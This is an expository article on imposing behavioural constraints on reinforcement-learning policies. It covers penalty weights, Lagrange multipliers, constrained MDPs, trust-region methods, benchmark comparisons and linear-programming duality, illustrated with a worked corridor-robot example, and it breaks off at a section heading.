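# Constraints on the behaviour of policies trained by reinforcement learning

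## Why a model-free learner has no built-in limits on behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today this rule is usually a neural network.

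People who put a policy to work usually want more than a high total reward. A warehouse operator, for example, wants fast robots that also rarely fall over. A behavioural constraint is a stated limit of this sort on what the policy does, separate from the reward it maximises. Model-free reinforcement learning is a large family of methods that, as the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines them, construct no model of the system's dynamics and so have no component that predicts what will follow from an action. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) states that these methods "lack an inherent mechanism" for imposing behavioural constraints. This gap comes from the definitions rather than from any particular algorithm, as a small invented example can show.

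### The corridor robot

A delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a desk. On its first step it starts either a 6-step route through a wet corridor or a 10-step route around it. Every step earns a reward of −1, so quicker deliveries score higher. On 1% of corridor crossings the robot slips and falls, which damages the parcel, but the designer forgot to include falls in the reward. The robot gets up and still arrives on the sixth step, so a delivery with a fall earns the same reward as one without.

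Formally this is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (here, where the robot stands and whether it is upright). The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$, and the environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and emits a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, one delivery in this case:

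$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode never ends. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes $\gamma$ as an assumption that the interaction stops at the next step with probability $1-\gamma$. The robot's deliveries always end, so we can set $\gamma = 1$, which gives the two routes returns of −6 and −10.

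A value function is the return one can expect from a given starting point if the policy makes all later choices:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a]$$

At the depot, $q$ is −6 for the corridor and −10 for the long route. The learning problem consists only of finding the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[v^\pi(s_0)]$, averaged over starting states.

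One more quantity matters for constraints. The visitation density is the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s), \qquad d^\pi(s,a) = d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

For undiscounted episodes like the robot's, the plain share of steps does the same job: a robot that always crosses spends one step in six on entering the corridor. The density gives a second way to write the expected return, which De Cooman and Suykens build on:

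$$(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for the pair. The falls are present in $d^\pi$, since the robot spends some small share of its steps on the floor. They drop out of the sum because the reward there is −1, as it is everywhere else.

### One cycle of learning

A model-free learner has access to neither $P$ nor the formula for $r$. It learns from samples, each recording a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of every state-action pair and repeatedly updates these estimates from the samples.

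Suppose the estimates at the depot currently stand at −10 for the long route and, wrongly, at −11 for the corridor. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random, since otherwise it would gather no data about the alternatives. This time the random choice lands on the corridor. The robot steps in, receives −1, and reaches a state whose best estimate is −5, for the five steps that remain. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed, with a step size $\eta$:

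$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the corridor estimate goes from −11 to −11 + 0.5 × (−1 − 5 + 11) = −8.5. That is above −10, so the policy favours the corridor from the next delivery on. Further crossings bring the estimate to −6, where it stays. If the robot had slipped on that first step, $r$ would still have been −1 and five steps would still have remained, so the new estimate would also have been −8.5.

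Other model-free methods differ mainly in how they change the policy. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. Actor-critic methods do the same but also use a learned value estimate, the critic, to make the learning signal less noisy. In all of these methods, the policy learns about its behaviour only through the return, a single number that training tries to increase, and the calculation has no separate term for limits on behaviour.

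TRPO and PPO, two popular actor-critic methods, limit how far the policy moves in a single update, but enough small updates can carry it anywhere. A designer can also block an action, by removing it from the list of available ones or by placing a filter after the policy, but then the knowledge that the action is bad comes from the designer, and the learning rule is unchanged. Operations researchers face the same problem when they apply these methods to planning. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that standard formulations do not naturally enforce the feasibility constraints that many planning problems have, and that users often have to add their own structure.

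### A penalty in place of a limit

The obvious remedy is to charge for crossings. Let each one cost $p$ in reward. The corridor now returns $-6-p$ and the long route still −10, so a policy that crosses with probability $x$ has the expected return

$$x(-6-p) + (1-x)(-10) = -10 + (4-p)\,x$$

For any $p$ below 4 the best choice is $x = 1$, and the robot crosses on every delivery, just as it did with no penalty. For any $p$ above 4 the best choice is $x = 0$. A penalty of 3.9 buys nothing and a penalty of 4.1 buys a total ban. (A designer who would accept occasional crossings finds no $p$ that singles them out, which makes this one of the problems that no fixed weighting solves.)

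The 4 is the advantage of the short cut, the difference between two returns. We can read it off in the example, but in a real task nobody knows it before training, because the purpose of training is to find good routes and estimate their returns. The threshold also depends on details that have nothing to do with safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the penalty applied at the corridor entrance, it drops to about 3.7. If the designer penalises falls instead of crossings, it becomes 400 per fall, since only one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall. A designer who judged a broken parcel to be as bad as a hundred lost steps, and set the penalty accordingly, would see no change in behaviour.

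Setting $p$ to a million works here as long as the long route is open. If someone blocks that route, and deliveries time out after 100 steps, waiting at the depot returns −100 and crossing returns −1,000,006, so the best policy is to wait.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow the range between penalty weights that are too low and too high can be. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty, tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent per combination. With the marker penalty alone, all seven agents met the requirement and many also did the task well. With the lava penalty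 added, 2 of 49 agents did the task well and met both requirements. With all three penalties, none of the 343 agents did the task well and met all three. The grid was coarse, and Roy and colleagues grant that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would ease the burden, but each combination tried would still require a full training run.

Roy and colleagues argue that even if the "reward hypothesis" is true, and any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, the right reward function may not be simple enough for a person to write down. The results in their grid suggest that three modest requirements may already be too many for guesswork.

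Tuning also cannot fix a problem that Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, which is that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the task and the requirement without stating the required level. An inspector cannot tell from "$p = 5$" how many falls the operator accepts. Lowering $p$ relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues limit this criticism to non-negotiable requirements. If the operator would trade parcels against minutes at a known rate, a penalty is the right tool. When there is a level to keep, the usual alternative is to count unwanted events in a second signal, the cost, and state a limit on it. The weight on the cost is then adjusted during training through a Lagrange multiplier.

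### Learning about a fall by falling

Even a well-chosen penalty affects behaviour only after the robot has incurred it. With $p = 10$, the estimates at the start of training don't reflect the penalty, and the robot has to cross to receive it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that, under random exploration, a learner must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, conclude that violations during learning are inevitable without a model of the environment. A neural network may generalise from one wet corridor to another, but only after the robot has been penalised for crossing one.

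The robot continues to enter the corridor even after the learner's estimate is right. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, random choices send it there on 5% of deliveries. Over 10,000 training deliveries after the learner has settled on the long route, that makes 500 crossings and about five falls. If the penalty applies to falls, the learner can also take a long time to detect the danger, because the chance of 100 crossings without a fall is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

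The lack of a model only partly explains why the learner has no built-in limits, since a model that starts out empty rules out nothing. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. Its method does learn a model, but it assumes a prior description of the dynamics with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays within the limit, with some margin, under all the dynamics that description allows. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) similarly assumes a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount. In the robot example, someone has to supply the knowledge that the long route is dry before learning starts.

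### What to limit, how strictly, and when

"The robot should not fall" still can't be trained for or checked, because it doesn't specify what quantity to limit. De Cooman and Suykens sort constraints by whether they cover single states and actions, transitions between consecutive ones, or whole trajectories. For the robot, one could cap the share of time in the corridor, the probability of choosing the entrance, the change of speed from one step to the next, or the total number of falls. One could also limit the order of events, for example by forbidding the robot to enter before it has checked the floor sensor.

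Strictness is a separate matter. In Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the main division runs between cumulative constraints, which bound a sum or an average over the episode, and instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. With $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, some common forms are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \epsilon, \qquad \Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t > \eta_c\Big) \le \epsilon, \qquad c_t \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t$$

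where $\epsilon$ is the allowed level and $\eta_c$ a threshold on the total. These can give opposite verdicts on the same policy. Take a working day of 100 deliveries as the episode and let the robot always cross. It falls once a day on average, so it meets a limit of one expected fall. The probability of at least one fall in the day is 63%, so it fails any reasonable bound on that probability, and "never" is out of the question. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places one more criterion between the average and the absolute, conditional value at risk, which looks at the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. The step-by-step kind is much the hardest to satisfy, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), because it must hold whatever the randomness in the environment does.

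A limit that applies only to the finished policy allows any number of falls during training. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms for constrained problems meet the limit at convergence but may break it while learning. That is fine in a good simulator, where breaches do no real damage. On a real robot, every intermediate policy must comply too, and Yang and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise tolerates poor performance during learning but not a breach of the safety limit.

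A constraint can apply throughout training and still allow some violations. Vignola and colleagues require the limit to hold in every training episode, but the limit is on an expected total, so an individual episode may exceed it by chance. Yang and colleagues instead require every state in every episode to satisfy the constraint.

Designers usually fix a constraint before deployment, and *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* warns that conditions can then change so that the constraint no longer suits them. Suppose the operator allows the robot 20 crossings a day because 1% of them end in a fall. If a new floor polish raises that rate to 2%, the robot can keep to its 20 crossings and still fall twice as often.

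## Limits on expected total cost, and what they leave open

Suppose the operator of the corridor robot accepts crossings on at most 20% of trips. The designer can then record a cost of 1 whenever the robot enters the corridor and 0 on every other step, so that the expected total cost of a delivery equals the probability $x$ of crossing. A problem with one reward to maximise and limits on one or more such totals is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

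$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_k, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$-th cost and $\epsilon_k$ is its limit. The expected total $J_{c_k}$ is defined like $J$, with the cost $c_k$ in place of the reward. Such a total is a value function, so a limit on it is called a value constraint.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a limit on expected total cost as the first of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They explain that it is popular because, if reward $r$ and cost $c$ share a discount factor, the value of $r + \lambda c$ is the value of $r$ plus $\lambda$ times the value of $c$, for any number $\lambda$. An ordinary reinforcement learner can therefore handle both as a single weighted reward.

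### The multiplier method

The Lagrangian method puts the return and the constraint into one function:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. In the policy step, $\lambda$ stays fixed and the learner improves the policy with $r - \lambda c$ as its reward. In the multiplier step, the learner measures the cost of the new policy and sets

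$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size. A cost above the limit raises the multiplier and a cost below it lowers the multiplier. The maximum with 0 keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus for crossing.

For the robot, $\lambda$ takes the place of the hand-set penalty $p$, with the same threshold: the best policy always crosses below 4 and never above it. Take a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 0.1, and let each policy step find the best policy for the current multiplier. A round with crossings then adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the multiplier, and a round without them subtracts 0.2:

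| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Robot crosses | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |

From round 7 on, the pattern repeats every five rounds, and the robot crosses in only one of the five. The average crossing rate is 20% and the average return is −9.2, the best possible within the limit. But no single round's policy crosses on 20% of trips. If the designer stops training after round 11, the finished robot never crosses, but after one more round it always does. A smaller step size narrows the band in which the multiplier moves, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes.

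### A tie at the best multiplier

We can see what goes wrong by setting $\lambda$ to exactly 4. The Lagrangian is then

$$-10 + 4x - 4\,(x - 0.2) = -9.2$$

for every crossing probability $x$. The value is right: −9.2 is the optimum of the constrained problem. This is no accident of the example, since CMDPs have no duality gap, which means that the best multiplier always gives the correct optimal value. What the multiplier fails to give is the policy. The right policy, $x = 0.2$, does maximise the weighted reward at $\lambda = 4$, but so do "always", "never" and everything in between, and the learner has no reason to prefer one to another. At any other multiplier, the right policy is not even among the best.

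*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents this problem as a monitoring task with three states, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ the agent must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or go back to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$ and at least a third in $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each state exactly a third of the time.

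No weighting of the rewards leads a learner to use that coin. Suppose the reward is 1 in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the learner spends half its time in $R_0$, which leaves at most half for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, but the task requires two thirds. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the learner goes to $R_1$ and stays there. If $\lambda_2$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_1$, it does the same with $R_2$. If both weights equal 1, every state gives the same reward and all policies tie.

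Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, for a convincing reason. An unconstrained decision problem always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, whereas a constrained one often has only random solutions. Every solution of the constrained problem must also maximise the weighted reward at the best multiplier. So when all the solutions are random, at least one non-random policy ties with them on weighted reward. If only one policy maximises the weighted reward at the best multiplier, that policy is the solution and the ordinary method approaches it.

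Some learners avoid exact ties because of a feature that serves another purpose. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common actor-critic method, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. With a bonus of weight 1 at the depot, the robot's best crossing probability becomes $1/(1+e^{\lambda-4})$, which falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. The multiplier can then settle at the value that makes this probability exactly 20%, which is about 5.4. In a longer task, though, the bonus adds randomness at every step, including steps where a random action only loses reward.

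### Keeping the multiplier running

The cycle in the robot example does satisfy the limit on average, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They assume that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that rewards stay within fixed bounds, and that what the agent collects in each round is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's value. The agent must keep acting on the best policy for the current multiplier and must keep updating the multiplier. Its long-run averages then meet every constraint with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$, where $B$ bounds the distance between a single reward and its required level. With one delivery per round, the robot has $B = 0.8$, so the bound allows a loss of 0.32 steps per delivery. (In the cycle above the loss is zero.)

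The guarantee covers the sequence of actions, not the policy at any one moment, so it no longer holds if the designer freezes the policy. The proposed remedy is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the learner samples many values of $\lambda$ and learns one policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that is good for each of them. In deployment the policy is fixed, but the multiplier keeps updating, and this changes the behaviour. The deployed robot would follow the rule "cross if $\lambda$ is below 4" while continuing to update $\lambda$, and so would go through the corridor on every fifth delivery.

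The tally is a form of memory because, as long as the multiplier never hits 0, its change since the start is proportional to the number of crossings so far minus the number permitted. A policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot use that history, so without the tally it would have to choose at random in order to cross on one trip in five.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a larger version of the monitoring task, in which the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. They ran the trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps, and every run met all four requirements.

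However, a policy can meet a limit on long-run average cost and still exceed it early on. With the numbers in the table, the robot crosses 24 times in its first 100 deliveries and 204 times in its first 1,000. A step size of 0.1 shrinks the bound on lost reward to 0.032, but the robot would then cross 49 times in a row before it first took the long route. The method also requires a cost signal in deployment, which is easy to arrange for crossings but much harder for a cost that a human labeller assigned during training.

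The designer can instead average the policies from all rounds, for instance by keeping them all and drawing one at random for each delivery. This works for a robot with two routes, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical for neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour, and the designer would have to store every network.

Most deep-learning implementations take a few gradient steps on the policy and then one on the multiplier, instead of finding the best policy in each round, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this version on the three-state task, the multiplier for $R_1$ passed its threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. In the meantime the multiplier kept growing, and the temporary violations were larger than with the method that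 had learned a policy for every multiplier in advance.

### Trust regions and projections

An older line of work applies the limit to the policy update directly. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, takes over TRPO's limit on the size of each update, known as a "trust region", and adds a prediction of the new policy's cost. Let $A_c^{\pi}(s,a) = q_c^\pi(s,a) - v_c^\pi(s)$ be the cost advantage, the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. The cost of a new policy $\pi'$ is then exactly

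$$J_c(\pi') = J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi'}}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

A new policy's expected cost depends on the states it will visit, but the learner only has data from the old policy. If the two policies are close, the old data is an adequate approximation. CPO therefore considers only updates inside the trust region. Among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, it picks the one that most improves the return. Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), from 2020, first takes a step that improves the return and then moves the result to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

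The tie affects neither method. A robot that crosses on 10% of trips would raise that share with each update and stop at 20%, because the limit bounds $x$ itself. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) points to other weaknesses, namely the computation needed to solve a quadratic program at every update and a sensitivity to approximation errors. Multiplier methods need only ordinary gradient steps, which is largely why they became the common choice for neural networks.

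### Several constraints at once

The multiplier update also solves the practical problem from the previous section, where Roy and colleagues tried 343 combinations of penalty weights and found none usable. Their solution keeps the three requirements, adds others, and uses the multiplier update to set the weights. They made three changes to the standard method.

A limit on expected total cost can be hard to choose, because a cost can have any scale and a designer who has never seen the task solved may not know whether a total of 5 or 500 is reasonable. One earlier group had to train an unconstrained agent to find out. Roy and colleagues allow only indicator costs, which are 1 when the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected total by $\sum_t \gamma^t$ then gives the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write the limit as a percentage.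 To demand the opposite behaviour, the designer swaps the 0 and the 1. The percentage refers to steps, not episodes. The robot that enters the corridor on 20% of its trips does so on about 2.2% of its steps, because an average trip takes 9.2 steps.

The second change deals with multipliers that grow too large. If the agent takes a long time to learn to meet a constraint, the multiplier keeps rising, and the policy updates become so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and give the main reward one of those weights. For the robot, a multiplier of 4 becomes a weight of 0.8 on crossings and 0.2 on the reward. The ratio between the weights can still grow without bound, so a constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay limited in size.

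In one experiment, an agent was trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. With ordinary Lagrange multipliers, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, both the multiplier and the critic's error stayed bounded.

The third change was to treat success as a constraint. Roy and colleagues' SAC agent could satisfy each of five constraints when it faced them one at a time. With all five together, it satisfied them but never learned to reach the goal, because nearly every way of moving towards the goal broke some constraint. Roy and colleagues therefore added a sixth constraint, that the agent should reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier for success then rose for as long as the agent failed, which pushed the agent through policies that violated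 the other limits to better ones that met them all.

Learning was even faster with what they call a bootstrap constraint. The agent rarely succeeds early in training, but the main reward also gives credit for progress towards the goal, so they used the success multiplier as the main reward's weight whenever the multiplier was larger than that reward's own weight. The same method worked with four behavioural constraints in a larger game world with uneven terrain and buildings, although training took up to 50 million steps.

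These results are a good reason to set limits instead of penalties when a designer cares about how the finished policy behaves. They don't help with safety during training, because the sixth constraint works by making temporary violations worthwhile. The designer also has to know that 99% success is achievable within the other five limits, because otherwise no policy can satisfy all six.

### The best policy sits on the limit

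*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no policy that maximises the reward alone meets the cost limit, then every optimal policy of the constrained problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. The theorem applies to discounted CMDPs with finitely many states and actions in which at least one policy meets the limit.

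The robot illustrates the proof. Suppose a supposedly optimal policy crosses on only 15% of trips, for a return of −9.4. If the robot instead follows the unconstrained best policy, which always crosses, on one trip in seventeen, the crossing rate rises to exactly 20% and the return to −9.2, so the first policy was not optimal. The same argument works in general because any mixture of two visitation densities is the density of some policy, and both return and cost are linear in the density. (The same linearity turns a CMDP with a known model into a linear program.) For neural networks, Fan and colleagues limit the result to policy classes that can attain the constrained optimum.

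The theorem applies to exact costs, but a learner has only estimates, and an optimum on the limit leaves no room for error. If the estimated crossing rate is 20% when the true rate is 22%, the learner stops at a policy that breaks the limit. If the estimate is too high, the policy is safe but gives up some return. Sampling error alone can make a policy that meets the limit appear to break it. A robot whose true rate is exactly 20% will cross more than 20 times in about 44% of batches of 100 deliveries. To leave a margin, a designer can train against a stricter limit, say 15%, and accept the loss of 0.2 steps per delivery.

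Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe how the same weakness arises in the algorithm. The critic that predicts cost can have a systematic offset, which in effect shifts the limit. They estimate the offset by comparing the critic's average prediction with the average cost of recent episodes, and subtract it. They call this a heuristic because the two averages come from different sets of states.

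Fan and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that a policy whose cost is below the limit often earns less reward than it could. Their algorithm has a term that lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under. On one simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than two competing methods, both of which settled well below the limit. Raising the cost to the limit is sensible if the limit already includes a safety margin. If it doesn't, doing so makes estimation errors more dangerous.

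### Benchmark results from 2026

Researchers usually compare these methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the locomotion tasks, such as Ant and Hopper, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. In the navigation tasks, such as PointGoal and CarGoal, it earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost for entering unsafe areas. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode.

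Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine tasks, with five training runs for each. PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CSPO is their own method, which adds an extra penalty as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and so doesn't have to wait for the multiplier to catch up. The extra penalty is smaller where the cost reacts strongly to changes in the policy, to avoid overshooting. The table gives return and then cost near the end of training for five of the tasks:

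| Task | PPO-Lag | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

Across nine tasks, PPO-Lag's final cost was within 2 points of the limit of 25 on six and above the limit on four. This is roughly what we would expect if good policies have costs close to the limit and the estimates are noisy. CSPO stayed below the limit on all nine tasks, usually with competitive returns, though on HalfCheetah another method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with CSPO's return of 2,008.

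Liu and colleagues found larger failures when they ran 500 evaluation episodes per method after training. SAC with a multiplier exceeded the limit on average cost in four of eight tasks. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 195, nearly eight times the limit, with a standard deviation of 389. TD3, another actor-critic method, reached a mean cost of 390 on Hopper under a stricter limit of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the multiplier falls once the policy is within the limit, so the policy goes back to pursuing reward and exceeds the limit again.

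Their own method nudges the policy towards nearby actions with a lower predicted cost, and keeps the weight on this nudge after the policy has become safe. Its SAC version met the limit of 25 on all eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Staying well below the limit can mean a lower reward. On CarGoal, this version earned a reward of 31.8 at a cost of 13.0. A SAC variant that updates its multiplier with a PID controller, a method from control engineering that responds to the trend and history of the violation as well as its current size, earned 34.8 at a cost of 23.1, also within the limit.

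Rankings from different papers are hard to reconcile. CPO reached a return of 22.6 on PointGoal in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues but 7.1 in the one by Liu and colleagues, who trained it for 3 million steps and note that methods of its type may need more. PID multipliers reached 26.2 on PointGoal with SAC in one study but 6.4 with PPO in the other. The base learner and the training budget can evidently matter as much as how a method handles the constraint.

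A policy can keep its mean cost within a limit and still have a few episodes with very high cost, so even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show how cost is spread over episodes. In the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, CVPO met the limit on PointGoal with a mean cost of 24.9, but the standard deviation across episodes was 25.3. On the same task, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) reported in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that 50% of episodes in the last tenth of training violated the constraint under CPO, and 47% under PPO-Lag.

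## How a constraint becomes a learned change to the reward

The multiplier method turned a limit on corridor crossings into a penalty of about 4 for entering the corridor. De Cooman and Suykens show that several other kinds of limit also become changes to the reward. Their framework, DualCRL, treats the visitation density as the unknown, applies the limit to it, and derives the resulting change to the reward. The derivation uses linear programming, which is optimisation where the objective and all constraints are linear in the unknowns.

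### Visitation densities as the unknowns

The expected return is linear in the visitation density $d(s,a)$, as the first section showed. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, the learning problem is

$$\max_{d \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a') \ \text{ for every } s$$

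The left side of this equation, called the flow condition, is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. On the right side, the first term covers episodes that start in $s$ and the second covers arrivals from the previous step. A table of non-negative numbers is the density of some policy exactly when it satisfies this equation in every state. Dividing the density of each state-action pair by the density of its state gives the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/d(s)$.

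The corridor robot has no discounting, so we can count expected visits per delivery instead of shares. The robot leaves the depot once per delivery, through the corridor $x$ times on average and by the long route $1-x$ times. The flow condition then requires each of the five remaining corridor steps to happen $x$ times and each of the nine remaining long-route steps to happen $1-x$ times. The total is $10 - 4x$ steps, for a return of $4x - 10$. Without the flow condition, the program would allow every count to be zero, which would mean delivering the parcel in no steps.

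With the operator's limit, the problem is to maximise $4x - 10$ subject to $x \le 0.2$. The solution is $x = 0.2$, with a return of −9.2.

### Deriving the penalty

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original. If either has a solution, both do, and their optimal values are equal. To find the partner here, attach a multiplier $v(s)$ to the flow condition of each state and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the limit $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon$. Then collect all the terms that contain $d(s,a)$:

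$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big[\,r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - v(s)\Big] + (1-\gamma)\Big(\sum_s \mu(s)\, v(s) + \lambda\epsilon\Big)$$

If the square bracket were positive for some pair, the expression could grow forever by giving that pair more density. The partner problem therefore requires every bracket to be zero or negative, and minimises what remains:

$$\min_{v,\ \lambda \ge 0} \ \mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] + \lambda\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ \text{ for every } s, a$$

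Without the $\lambda$ terms, the solution is the ordinary optimal value function, because $v(s)$ must be at least the value of every action and the minimisation lowers it to the value of the best one. With them, the reward becomes $r - \lambda c$ and the objective gains an extra term, but the problem is otherwise the same. The penalty $\lambda c$ comes from collecting terms and is not a separate assumption.

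(De Cooman and Suykens call the value problem the primal and the density problem the dual. Work on CMDPs usually has the names the other way round, so I will avoid both.)

For the robot, with $v$ for the value at the depot, the value problem is to minimise $v + 0.2\lambda$ subject to $v \ge -6 - \lambda$ and $v \ge -10$. When $\lambda$ is below 4, the smallest possible objective is $-6 - 0.8\lambda$, which falls as $\lambda$ grows. When $\lambda$ is above 4, it is $-10 + 0.2\lambda$, which rises. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda = 4$, where the objective is −9.2, the same as in the density problem.

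At this multiplier, the step into the corridor earns −5 instead of −1. The other five steps bring the total to −10, the same as the long route's return. The depot's adjusted value is then −10, although the robot's true return is −9.2. The difference of 0.8 is the average penalty per trip, since a penalty of 4 applies on a fifth of trips. The term $\lambda\epsilon$ adds this difference back.

### Five kinds of change to the reward

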